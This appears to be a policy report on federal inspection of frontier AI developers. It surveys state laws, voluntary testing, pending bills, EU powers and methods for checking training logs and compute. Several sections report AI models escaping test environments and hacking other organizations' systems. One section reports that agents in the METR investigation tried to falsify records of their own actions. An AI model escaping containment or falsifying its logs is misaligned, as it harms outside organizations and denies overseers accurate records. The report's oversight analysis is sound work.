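# Mandatory federal inspections and no-notice audits of AI developers: feasibility, staffing and trade secrets

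## What is a federal inspection of an AI developer, and what oversight exists now?

In a federal inspection of an AI developer, government officials use a legal power to gain access to a company's premises, records, computer systems and staff, either in person or over a network. The companies in question are frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Laws usually identify them by revenue and by compute, the amount of computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Federal inspectors already enter slaughterhouses, drug factories, nuclear plants and banks. As of early December 2026, no US agency had a comparable power over AI model development, though several bills before Congress would create one.

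Suppose a developer has told a federal agency that its next model is still in early training and that only a small research group uses it. Two engineers and a lawyer from the agency arrive at the company's headquarters, show their credentials and hand over a written statement of their authority and what they will check. They ask for the logs of the training run, which record when it began, how many chips it has used and how often it stopped and restarted. They interview the engineer who runs the computing cluster and, separately, one who designs safety tests. They also ask to see the current model and a list of the employee accounts that have sent it requests in the past month. If the list has four hundred names, the inspectors have learned, without testing the model, that the company's statement about who uses it was false.

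An evaluation measures what a model can do or tends to do, such as whether it can break into a computer network or whether it behaves differently when it appears to be under observation. An audit checks a company's practices against a stated standard, and either a government or a private firm can carry one out. Their results can differ, since a company with excellent procedures may still train a dangerous model. An inspection can include both an evaluation and an audit. Its distinguishing feature is legal power, which means officials do not depend on the company's goodwill for what they see.

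Inspections also differ in what triggers them and how much warning the company gets. In an announced inspection, the agency sets a date in advance, which gives the company time to gather records and free up the right staff, but also to clean up problems before inspectors arrive. A no-notice inspection comes without warning. A for-cause inspection follows an incident, a complaint or a specific suspicion, and may be announced or unannounced. A resident inspector works at the company permanently, so notice matters much less for what the inspector sees day to day.

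### What there is to inspect

An AI developer's offices house little besides its staff. The physical work of training happens in data centers, where many thousands of specialized chips run for weeks or months on a single model. Developers often rent this capacity from cloud companies, which have their own records of how many chips each developer used and when. An inspector could compare those records with that developer's account.

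The rest is digital: the code that controls training, the logs from the training run, the results of the company's own safety tests (including any it decided not to publish), and the model's weights. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI rules from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, defines weights as the numerical parameters that determine how a network turns inputs into outputs. For practical purposes, the weights are the model, and they are stored in a file that anyone with the right permissions can copy to a building in another state.

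Developers also use models they have not released. Employees may have a new model write code or run experiments for months before any customer sees it, and some models are never sold. A regulator that looks only at products will miss this use. Staff are also an important source of information, because they know which tests the company skipped and which warnings it did not act on, and these are not always logged.

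All this makes it hard to define the "facility" to be inspected. A nuclear reactor is at a single site, and an inspector there is close to what could go wrong. A frontier developer might have its headquarters in San Francisco, train its models in rented data center space in three other states, keep its logs with an outside software service and employ engineers who work from home. A statute that let officials enter "facilities" would plainly cover the headquarters, but whether it covered the rented space or the software service would depend on the drafting. Legislators could instead let officials inspect the company's records wherever they are kept. But firms that are not AI developers would then hold much of the evidence.

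California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have placed duties on AI developers, compute providers and auditors. CSIS noted that the bill's successor in California and a similar law in New York bind only developers.

### What the states require

California's successor law is SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December, and Illinois adopted SB 315 in July 2026. At their core, all three laws require a developer to write a safety framework, assess its models for dangerous capabilities, take measures against the risks it finds, and publish the framework, usually with the option of redacting it. The laws address extreme harms. In the state bills that CSIS compared, a risk counts as catastrophic somewhere above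 50 to 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027. It covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, requires them to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers (2026), in *New York RAISE Act*. California's law has been in force since January 2026. It allows 15 days for most incident reports, though the deadline depends on severity, and it protects whistleblowers, which New York's does not.

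The state laws differ most on whether an outside party must check the developer's work. New York's bill originally required a third-party check, but the requirement met fierce opposition and was not in the signed text. California legislators added a similar requirement in July 2025 and removed it before passage. Both states still require developers to disclose whether they used an outside evaluator. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. Those audits start in 2028.

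*Trust but Verify* (2026), a paper by Ziosi, Scott Singer and others for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the California model as a division of labor. Because companies hold most of the technical expertise, the state trusts them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while public bodies verify their claims. The trust part of the model is well advanced, but according to the paper, California still has to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

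None of the measures that recur in the CSIS comparison gives officials a right to enter a developer's premises, read its training logs or question its engineers. A published framework describes what a company intends to do. An incident report arrives only if the company notices the incident, judges it serious enough and files the report. Whistleblower protection can bring out information the company would rather keep private, but only if an employee is willing to take the risk. The Illinois audit, which a private auditor will conduct, will come closest to an inside look at a developer.

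### Federal testing by agreement

The federal government's main technical body for frontier AI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements. It already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic when it announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on May 5, 2026 (NIST, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models.

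Although access is voluntary, developers frequently give CAISI versions of a model with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can find out what the model is able to do as well as what it does with them in place. Evaluators from other agencies can take part, and some testing can happen in classified settings. But the testing covers only models that the company has chosen to hand over. NIST described the agreements as covering evaluation, research and information sharing. The government would not learn through them about a model that a developer had kept to itself.

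In April 2026 Anthropic limited the release of Mythos, a model that could find and exploit software vulnerabilities on its own. *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) recounts that the UK's AI Security Institute found Mythos could, with some reliability, carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take people about 20 hours. In response, the White House briefly considered the stricter step of making review before release compulsory, and Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, spoke publicly of models being "proven safe" first.

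The executive order that President Trump signed on June 2, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), was milder. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified process that measures their cyber capabilities. Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Nothing in these provisions may be read as authorizing a mandatory license, preclearance or permit. The order covers what a finished or nearly finished model can do to computer networks, but not how the company trained it or what else is in training.

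Outsiders cannot easily judge how the arrangement works in practice. The administration finalized the testing framework in August but had not published it by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The day before, 28 organizations had asked the president to release it, in the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group. The signatories ranged from Americans for Prosperity on the right to the Center for American Progress on the left. They accepted that some parts might have to stay secret, but argued that a framework known only to the largest companies could entrench those companies and invite regulatory capture.

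CAISI has also become less visible. According to a November Associated Press (AP) story, officials had asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office (PBS News, *AP sources*, 2026). By then the center had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to an AP story published by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

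### The incidents of 2026

Testing a model before release makes most sense if the danger starts at release, but in the summer of 2026 several developers disclosed incidents that had begun earlier, during their own testing. In July, OpenAI said two of its models had escaped a test environment and hacked another company during a test of their capabilities (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI models escaped testing environment*, 2026). Anthropic later reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from evaluation environments and entered other organizations' systems without authorization. Meta also disclosed a testing incident.

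OpenAI also stopped some of its work. In August it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards, as Axios (2026) reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*. From September 20 to October 1 it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access, according to the company's own account in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). There is no particular reason to doubt that account, but no public official had the power to go and check whether the training runs had stopped or what the research model had done while it was connected.

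The public learns about these events largely from the companies, whose statements can leave things out. In late September, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, as recounted in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). If that report is right, the most useful evidence was in employees' memories and messages. An interview might have uncovered it, but an evaluation of the finished model would not have.

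The incidents changed what advocates asked for and shifted the debate from testing products to what goes on inside the companies. On September 16, ARI (2026) and 19 other organizations wrote to the leaders of the US Senate that companies had not been fully transparent about losing control of unreleased models. They wanted independent examination of both the models and their development, before companies deploy a model internally and before they sell it. They wrote that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". None of this shows that inspectors would have prevented the escapes.

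### The White House accord

The administration responded with the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, an agreement that Trump signed on September 29, 2026 with the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (now the AI arm of SpaceX). The text fills one page, and the signatures are on a second.

The accord commits the companies to what it calls four layers of controls and auditing, as reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). First, each company is to have internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including whether the model enters other systems in unintended ways. Second, an internal team checks that these controls work. Third, an independent external auditor or evaluator checks them again. Fourth, an independent board committee receives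 reports from all of these people and makes sure the company fixes the problems they find.

This goes further inside the companies than CAISI's testing does, since it covers training as well as the resulting model. However, none of the four layers is a government body. The auditor works for the company it examines and reports to that company's board. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", while Trump adviser David Sacks, in Basu's account, presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety. The accord and CAISI's testing agreements also cover different companies. Microsoft has a testing agreement but is not among the accord's six signatories, and Meta signed the accord but was not on CSIS's June list of companies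 with testing agreements.

The original text set no deadlines, but the companies agreed to some on December 3 at a meeting with the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a roadmap and timeline for its technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place. The companies "will aim to" have the board committee meet by the same date to review compliance, according to the White House wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

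Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The order of the dates is also a little odd, because an audit measures practice against a standard, but the auditor is due a month before the standards, which the companies will write for themselves. The roadmap covers safety controls, so a developer could publish it without revealing anything about the models it plans to train.

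The president probably could not turn these promises into a duty to admit inspectors on his own. Ball and Frazier reviewed the statutes he might use in May 2026 and found that none fits well. The nearest is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which President Biden used in 2023 to require developers to report on model testing, under an order that Trump rescinded in 2025. One part of the act lets the government gather information from companies, including by "inspecting their books, records and properties". But that provision is meant to find weak points in the supply chains the country would need in a war or similar emergency, and Ball and Frazier thought it an unlikely basis for compelled vetting of AI models.

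They also argued that federal testing need not be mandatory, because no company wants to be the one that skipped it just before a wave of cyberattacks. That is a fair point about new models' releases, which are public and dated. The argument is weaker for models that a company is still testing or uses only in-house, because outsiders may never learn that those models exist.

The government does have other binding tools. On June 12, 2026, it used an export control directive to block non-US citizens from accessing Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable. Such an order controls who may use a model, and officials can issue it without inspecting the company. A standing right to inspect would almost certainly need an act of Congress.

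## What inspection powers do current proposals contain?

Several bills and drafts before Congress would let outsiders examine frontier developers, and they differ most on who would do the examining. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies. The MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act would rely on independent verification organizations (IVOs), which are private auditors licensed by the government. None of the three was law in early December 2026. Public accounts describe tests and audits rather than surprise visits.

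| Proposal | Status | Who would examine developers, and when | Government's main power |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | House discussion draft, December 2026 | Government evaluators inside the company, before a model's internal use or release | Block a release; order an emergency halt |
| MONITOR Act | Senate bill, December 2026 | IVOs, before release | Withhold approval for a release |
| FRONTIER Act | House bill, July 2026; revised in November | IVOs | Block dangerous models (revised version) |
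| Great American AI Act | House discussion draft, June 2026 | IVOs, on an ongoing basis | License the auditors; enforce jointly with states |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Senate bill, 2025 | Energy Department, before release | Keep untested models off the market |
| Anthropic's draft | Leaked in October 2026 | Private evaluators registered with the Commerce Department, periodically | Block a model that poses an imminent and very large risk |
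| ASSURE Act | California bill, December 2026 | Outside auditors inside the company | Stop training in an emergency |

### Government evaluators inside the company

Two House Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act (Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence) on November 19, 2026 and draft text on December 2. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test each model before the company deployed it to customers or staff. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block the release of any that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

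Testing before internal use would be a large change from CAISI's voluntary agreements, which don't cover models that a company keeps unreleased. An on-site evaluator is more likely to learn of such a model. But a right to test models is narrower than a right to examine the company, so the reach of an inspection would depend largely on whether evaluators could also review access logs and training logs and interview staff.

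CAISI would find it hard to enforce another part of the draft without such records. This part would let it require developers to specify and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" to development, and to maintain set levels of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. Tests of a finished model can't show how much of the work behind it other models did, so an agency that limited automation would have to examine how the company works.

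They consider timing the draft's main weakness. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halt orders almost at once, but most of the other measures would not take effect for 18 months. Until then, the Secretary would have no evaluators to identify which model to stop, and would probably rely on the developer's own reports, CAISI's voluntary tests or a whistleblower.

In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Jacobs' office, Jacobs argued that "no industry gets to police itself" and pointed to models that had broken out of test environments. Maloy argued more modestly that companies should have to show they had "done their homework" before wide use, and said the bill would bring in outsiders to check it. Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking comments, so the provisions may well change.

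### Licensed private auditors

IVOs were already central to the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released on June 4, 2026. The draft would have required every large frontier developer to hire at least one IVO licensed by CAISI, according to the *Trahan-Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026), from Trahan's office. The IVO would have continually assessed whether the developer's safety framework reduced catastrophic risks to an acceptable level. Those risks included cyberattacks, help with biological or nuclear weapons, and loss of control over a model.

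The sponsors chose private auditors because they saw them as "inherently more agile than a federal regulator" and able to use the same technology as the developers. Such an audit starts from a framework that the developer wrote. It can show that the developer is not following the framework or that the framework is too weak. It is less suited to discovering a project that the framework never mentions, unless the auditor can also examine records with no obvious connection to the framework.

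The draft would also have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. Trahan had already drawn considerable criticism for this provision, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The House Democratic Commission on AI announced its opposition within hours of the release, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Industry, civil society and labor groups also opposed the draft, but the Washington Examiner still considered it the best chance yet for significant federal action in *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

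Obernolte introduced a successor, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill, H.R. 9925, as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would license and oversee the IVOs, register developers and receive incident reports. The *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section* (2026), from Trahan's office, describes the Under Secretary's rulemaking authority as narrow. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to issue three sets of rules: minimum requirements for safety frameworks, requirements for licensing and overseeing IVOs, and criteria for deciding when a change to a model or a framework is significant.

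The Under Secretary could also reduce the number of developers the law covers by raising any of its thresholds for compute, revenue or spending. The spending threshold is useful because a company can spend heavily on training long before it earns anything.

*Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, points out some less prominent changes. The deadline for reporting incidents fell from 15 days in the June draft to 72 hours. The bill defines a critical safety incident by four triggers, three of which can be met without any harm occurring. A public register would list the large developers, which would also have to disclose their owners. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, would report every year on whether the auditors remained independent of the companies they audit.

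A register would give inspectors a list of companies to visit, but the bill is vague about the office that would send them. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, another LessWrong post, notes that the Commerce Secretary could appoint the Under Secretary without Senate confirmation, unlike the department's other under secretaries. The post attributes this to the June draft, which gave most of the same duties to a CAISI director appointed in the same way. FRONTIER does not mention CAISI, so it is unclear whether the new office would take on the staff who now test models for the government.

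Trahan released a revised FRONTIER Act in November without Obernolte as a formal cosponsor. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight*, from Obernolte's office, Scott Peters, a Democrat who backed the July version, had praised that version for offering uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork". But the revised bill leaves stronger state laws in place. Hashim and colleagues call it the least prescriptive of the three main bills because it sets no binding federal safety standards, although it would let the government block dangerous models.

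Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3. In September, he had written that one of the most promising ideas was "truly independent monitors within the AI companies", who could evaluate risks and report them (Schiff, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, 2026). He argued that only legislation could require this of every company. His bill relies on independent verification organizations (IVOs) and adds a licensing requirement, under which a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model.

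A licensing requirement gives the government leverage even without a right of entry. The government could deny approval to a developer that turned auditors away, and few companies would give up a product to avoid an audit. But if MONITOR's approval requirement applies only at release, this threat is weak for a model that the company plans to keep in-house.

### Direct testing by a federal department

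In 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would create an evaluation program in the Department of Energy. Developers of models above a compute threshold would have to take part before putting those models on the market, as Biometric Update explained in *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The department could request materials including a model's code, training data and weights, and could fine a developer for each day it failed to comply.

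That is a strong power to demand material, but it works by request, so the company would know what the department wanted and would assemble the answer itself. Officials might obtain the weights of a model they already knew about, but they could not walk through the building to check for others. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill.

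Also in September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, but would override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). A narrower House proposal, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would have CAISI track how far AI systems can develop new models on their own. Rep. Whitesides's office presented it as a response to a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the government to support work on ways to deliberately pace automated AI development. CAISI would learn more from this monitoring about the industry-wide trend than about what any one company was doing at a given time.

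The idea of federal AI licensing predates all of these bills. In 2024, the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, published model legislation for a new agency that would issue permits for the riskiest AI systems. The same year, a group of senators introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act*, which would have set up an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. Neither proposal became law.

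The current bills will not become law soon either. Any bill that Congress has not passed by January 3, 2027, when the next Congress begins, will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats are due to take control then, which may help the SAFE and MONITOR Acts, but the president would still have to sign them or Congress would have to override his veto.

### Notice, refusal and secrets

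A law that grants a power of inspection normally specifies where officials may go, at what hours and with how much warning. Hashim and colleagues do not mention unannounced entry in their comparison of SAFE, MONITOR and FRONTIER, and neither does the announcement of the SAFE outline, so neither source treats it as an important feature. The proposals could still allow it, because a single clause can grant the power, or the responsible agency might add the details later by rule.

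The importance of no-notice visits depends on who inspects. Evaluators who work at a company's headquarters do not need surprise visits there, although they might still want to visit a rented data center in another state without warning. A private auditor is more likely to arrive on a date the developer knows. Congress could require some IVO visits to be unannounced, but the developer would then have to give surprise access to a contractor it was paying.

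The proposals also differ in what a company would risk by refusing inspection. The SAFE outline provides for civil penalties and emergency authority to stop dangerous models. Under MONITOR, the developer might lose its permission to release a model. Hawley and Blumenthal's daily fines would grow until the company complied. A developer with billions of dollars in revenue might rather pay a small fine than show officials its unreleased research.

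Protecting secrets would be hardest under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, because the department could ask for the model weights. An evaluator who tests a model on the company's own computers does not need to take a copy. An IVO could expose one company's methods to a competitor if the same staff audited both. According to the Washington Examiner, some industry objections to the Great American AI Act concerned its rules on auditing and data sharing.

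### Proposals from companies and advocates

In October 2026, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating on Capitol Hill. The bill would have independent evaluators register with the Commerce Department and periodically evaluate a company and its frontier models, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill* (2026). Developers could pay the evaluators if the payment did not depend on the results. Evaluators who found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment.

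The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. If an inspector found that a company had lost track of what its models were doing, or had hidden its test results, the government still couldn't block a model without showing that it posed an imminent risk of this kind.

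An Anthropic spokesperson described the proposals as "sensible policies" that the company had been advocating since June. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it could make stopping a dangerous release legally harder than it already is. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company said it would revise the text in response to anger from other safety advocates.

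OpenAI had published its own blueprint for a federal framework in June, which included evaluations for severe risks, third-party audits and conditions on government purchasing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objected that the blueprint lists duties that have to be met in order, and that it leaves out the early steps. The blueprint's most important requirements depend on testing methods that do not yet exist. The same objection applies to most of the bills, because an inspector with full access still needs to know what would count as a failure. FRONTIER at least sets deadlines for some of the rules.

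ARI, the advocacy group behind the September letter to Senate leaders, proposes for-cause examinations in its framework, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*. These suit cases like last summer's escapes, where something has gone wrong and the question is what the company knew. They are less useful for a problem that nobody outside the company has noticed, because there may be nothing to trigger an examination. In the letter, ARI and its cosigners also argued that the government, rather than the companies, should set the standards that auditors apply.

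### The case for relying on existing agencies

The main alternative to a new inspectorate is to leave oversight with the agencies that already regulate each industry. The White House took this view in its National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence, published in spring 2026. It urged Congress to "not create any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI" and favored existing agencies and industry-led standards, according to the privacy association IAPP's *A view from DC*.

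The approach suits many uses of AI. The Food and Drug Administration knows far more about medical devices than a new AI office would, and a bank examiner is well placed to ask how a lender uses a model. But these agencies see AI only once it enters their industry. When OpenAI's models escaped a test environment in July, no drug, loan or aircraft was involved, and it is hard to say which existing regulator would have had reason to be on site.

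The administration has also moved somewhat from its own position. ARI writes that the administration now regularly prevents the release of frontier models on criteria it has not specified, and Hashim and colleagues describe MONITOR's licenses as, in effect, a formal version of that practice. If these accounts are right, developers already face something like a licensing system, without published rules or any inspection of the evidence they supply, so they too have a reason to want a statute.

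Modest bills may also be easier to pass. CSIS compared state proposals and found that the most demanding ones had failed, while those close to existing industry practice had become law. A federal bill that puts government evaluators in every company may meet the same resistance. SAFE has one Republican sponsor but would need many more supporters to reach a majority.

### California's auditor bill

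California lawmakers introduced the ASSURE Act (AB 1) on December 7, 2026. The bill would place outside auditors inside AI companies and let state officials halt a model's training in an emergency, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *California lawmakers introduce Assure Act to place auditors inside AI firms* (2026), which cites a Wall Street Journal report. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan is the bill's author, and the advocacy groups Secure AI Project and Encode AI are its sponsors, according to her office's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026).

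Unlike bills that mainly control releases, ASSURE includes the power to stop training. An auditor inside the company might see a reason to use that power during a training run, whereas a periodic audit could easily miss it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, a close reading of the new California bills, strongly endorsed ASSURE, assuming legislators would fix its technical problems. He thought it would bring the state's existing law, SB 53, closer to what it should have been from the start.

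He also endorsed SB 27, a much more aggressive bill from Josh Becker that would limit the share of compute a developer could spend on AI research and delay the use of new models for that research. To enforce either restriction, officials would need to know what each block of computing time was for. They could not learn this from a developer's products, so they would need access to internal records and people able to interpret them.

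Federal law could override California's. Newsweek, in *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026), warned that the Great American AI Act, if adopted as written, might conflict with some of the new proposals. However, the three federal bills now getting the most attention would leave stronger state laws in place, so if California acts first, companies might have state auditors on site before any federal evaluator arrives.

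### What the European Union can do

The EU already has binding powers over the same companies. Since August 2, 2026, its AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026). Unlike CAISI, the Commission can respond with a fine when a developer withholds information.

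These powers work largely at a distance. Under Articles 91 and 92 of the act as adopted in 2024, the Commission can demand documents and information, and can request access to a model, including its source code, through a programming interface or other technical means. The request must state its purpose and set a deadline, so the company gets notice. Neither article mentions entering premises. Article 75 separately gives the EU's AI Office the powers of a market surveillance authority over AI systems that a developer builds on its own model, and in EU product law those powers include unannounced on-site inspections. But Article 75 covers finished systems such as chatbots, so using it to inspect a training run in California would be hard to justify.

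The first serious test may be the formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI that the Commission plans to open as early as December 2026, according to a Reuters account of a Bloomberg report on December 4. The plan follows escapes from test environments that both companies disclosed. By mid-October, the Commission had reportedly asked them how they contain and test their models (The Next Web, *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks*, 2026). Some lawyers argue that the act does not apply to this kind of testing at all because it exempts research. American legislators could avoid that dispute by explicitly covering internal testing and internal use in a bill, as the SAFE draft does at least for models that a company deploys to its own staff.

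## How would inspectors check a company's account of what it is building?

Inspection is easier if the company has already described its work in writing, because officials can then arrive with a list of statements to test. The natural document to use is a development roadmap, which sets out a developer's planned training runs, expected capabilities, internal uses and safety milestones.

No US law requires a company to give an account of what it is building. California's SB 53 comes closest, requiring developers to send the state quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. But the law does not specify which facts about internal use belong in the summaries, as Charnock, Moreno and colleagues note in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026). The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would require much more disclosure, but only before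 deployment. *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), a mostly favorable analysis from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls the lack of required disclosure before training or internal use a missed opportunity.

### What a company could file

A useful roadmap would list each current or planned large training run, with its dates, data center and expected compute. It would also name the models that staff use before release and the tests a new model must pass before training continues or more staff get access.

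Charnock and colleagues list questions that inspectors could ask about internal use, including how long models usually work without human steering (seconds, hours or days), what share of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews, and how much of the company's internal computing goes to models that the public can't use. Competitors might learn from some of the answers about a new training run long before the model's release. The paper therefore suggests that companies publish summaries and give regulators the details privately.

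ARI proposes that developers file regular reports on the automation of AI research and development (R&D). The schedule is modeled on public companies' reports to the Securities and Exchange Commission, with a filing every quarter and another within four business days of discovering a material change. Developers would report the share of compute that goes to autonomous work in each category of research, and the share of the resulting outputs that humans examined. They could add estimates of their own, such as how many researcher hours the AI work saved, but only as a supplement. An examiner can check compute use against logs, while an estimate of saved hours depends heavily on who makes it.

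These filings would be confidential, except for public summaries of the part on safety and oversight. The developer would have to keep the underlying records, and the regulator could examine them if it had questions about a filing. Companies would face penalties for knowingly false statements or missing records, but not for honest mistakes they corrected or merely for disclosing something unwelcome.

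A roadmap includes statements about the past, the present and the future. Suppose a company reports that it finished training one model in August, is now training another on 60,000 chips and will start a third in March. Inspectors can check the first statement against logs, invoices and the finished model. They can check the second by watching the run on the cluster's monitoring systems and counting its chips. They have no records to check the third against, because that run has not happened yet.

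For the March run, inspectors can only check whether the plan fits the company's other preparations. If the company describes the run as small but has reserved 200,000 chips from a cloud provider, or has told its board to expect its largest model yet, inspectors would have reason to question the plan. Budgets and hiring can also hint at a larger run. A consistent plan is weaker evidence of what the company will do, because it might change its mind in February for honest reasons, and inspectors would struggle to prove that it never meant what it filed. Congress could reduce this problem by requiring developers to notify the agency before starting any run above a set size. By April, inspectors could tell from the logs whether a large run had started without notice.

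### Fixing the declaration and saving the logs

An inspection would start with the wording of the declaration. A responsible company officer would confirm what it covers and as of what date. It might cover, for example, every training job since July 1 that used more than 1,000 chips. Inspectors and the company would also have to agree whether a run that crashed and restarted counts once or twice, and whether further training of an existing model counts as a new run. Otherwise, the company could answer almost any discrepancy by saying it had understood the question differently.

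Inspectors would next check the company's logs. A cluster's scheduler, the software that assigns chips to jobs, can record who started each job, when, and on how many chips. Other systems record code changes, saved versions of models, and employees' use of those models. Companies may routinely delete such data to save storage, so a retention rule has to be in force well before the visit. On arrival, inspectors would have the company stop automatic deletion and set aside a copy that nobody can edit. An unannounced visit gives the company less time to alter the logs beforehand.

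The best public example of such work followed OpenAI's July incident, in which its models hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI reviewing records. The AI agents had looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions and had succeeded in parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts the team evaluated, though all the falsifications the team saw were small. Inspectors in most industries only have to worry about people altering records, but at an AI developer the preserved copy also has to be kept where the models can't reach it.

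The investigation also shows how hard it is to get a complete set of records. The first visit lasted two days and was supposed to be the only one, but the investigators went back with questions about how OpenAI had put its datasets together. After their second report noted gaps, OpenAI invited them for a third visit and gave them a fuller set of transcripts. Even then, a small fraction of the relevant activity was missing. The team ended up with about 1,300 very long transcripts and left much of the reading to AI agents, which METR describes as often unreliable. OpenAI cooperated throughout, but a company that wanted to keep the gaps could have said that the first dataset was all it had.

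### Balancing the compute

To reconcile compute, inspectors estimate how much computing the company's chips could have done in a given period. They compare this with the company's account of how the chips were used, including training, experiments, serving customers and time spent idle. Purchase records and cloud invoices help inspectors count the chips.

Take an invented company with 100,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 FLOP per second. This is the speed that Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, uses for Nvidia's H100 chip. The chips run for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, at 40% utilization, meaning that 40% of their peak speed goes into useful arithmetic. Their output is:

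100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP

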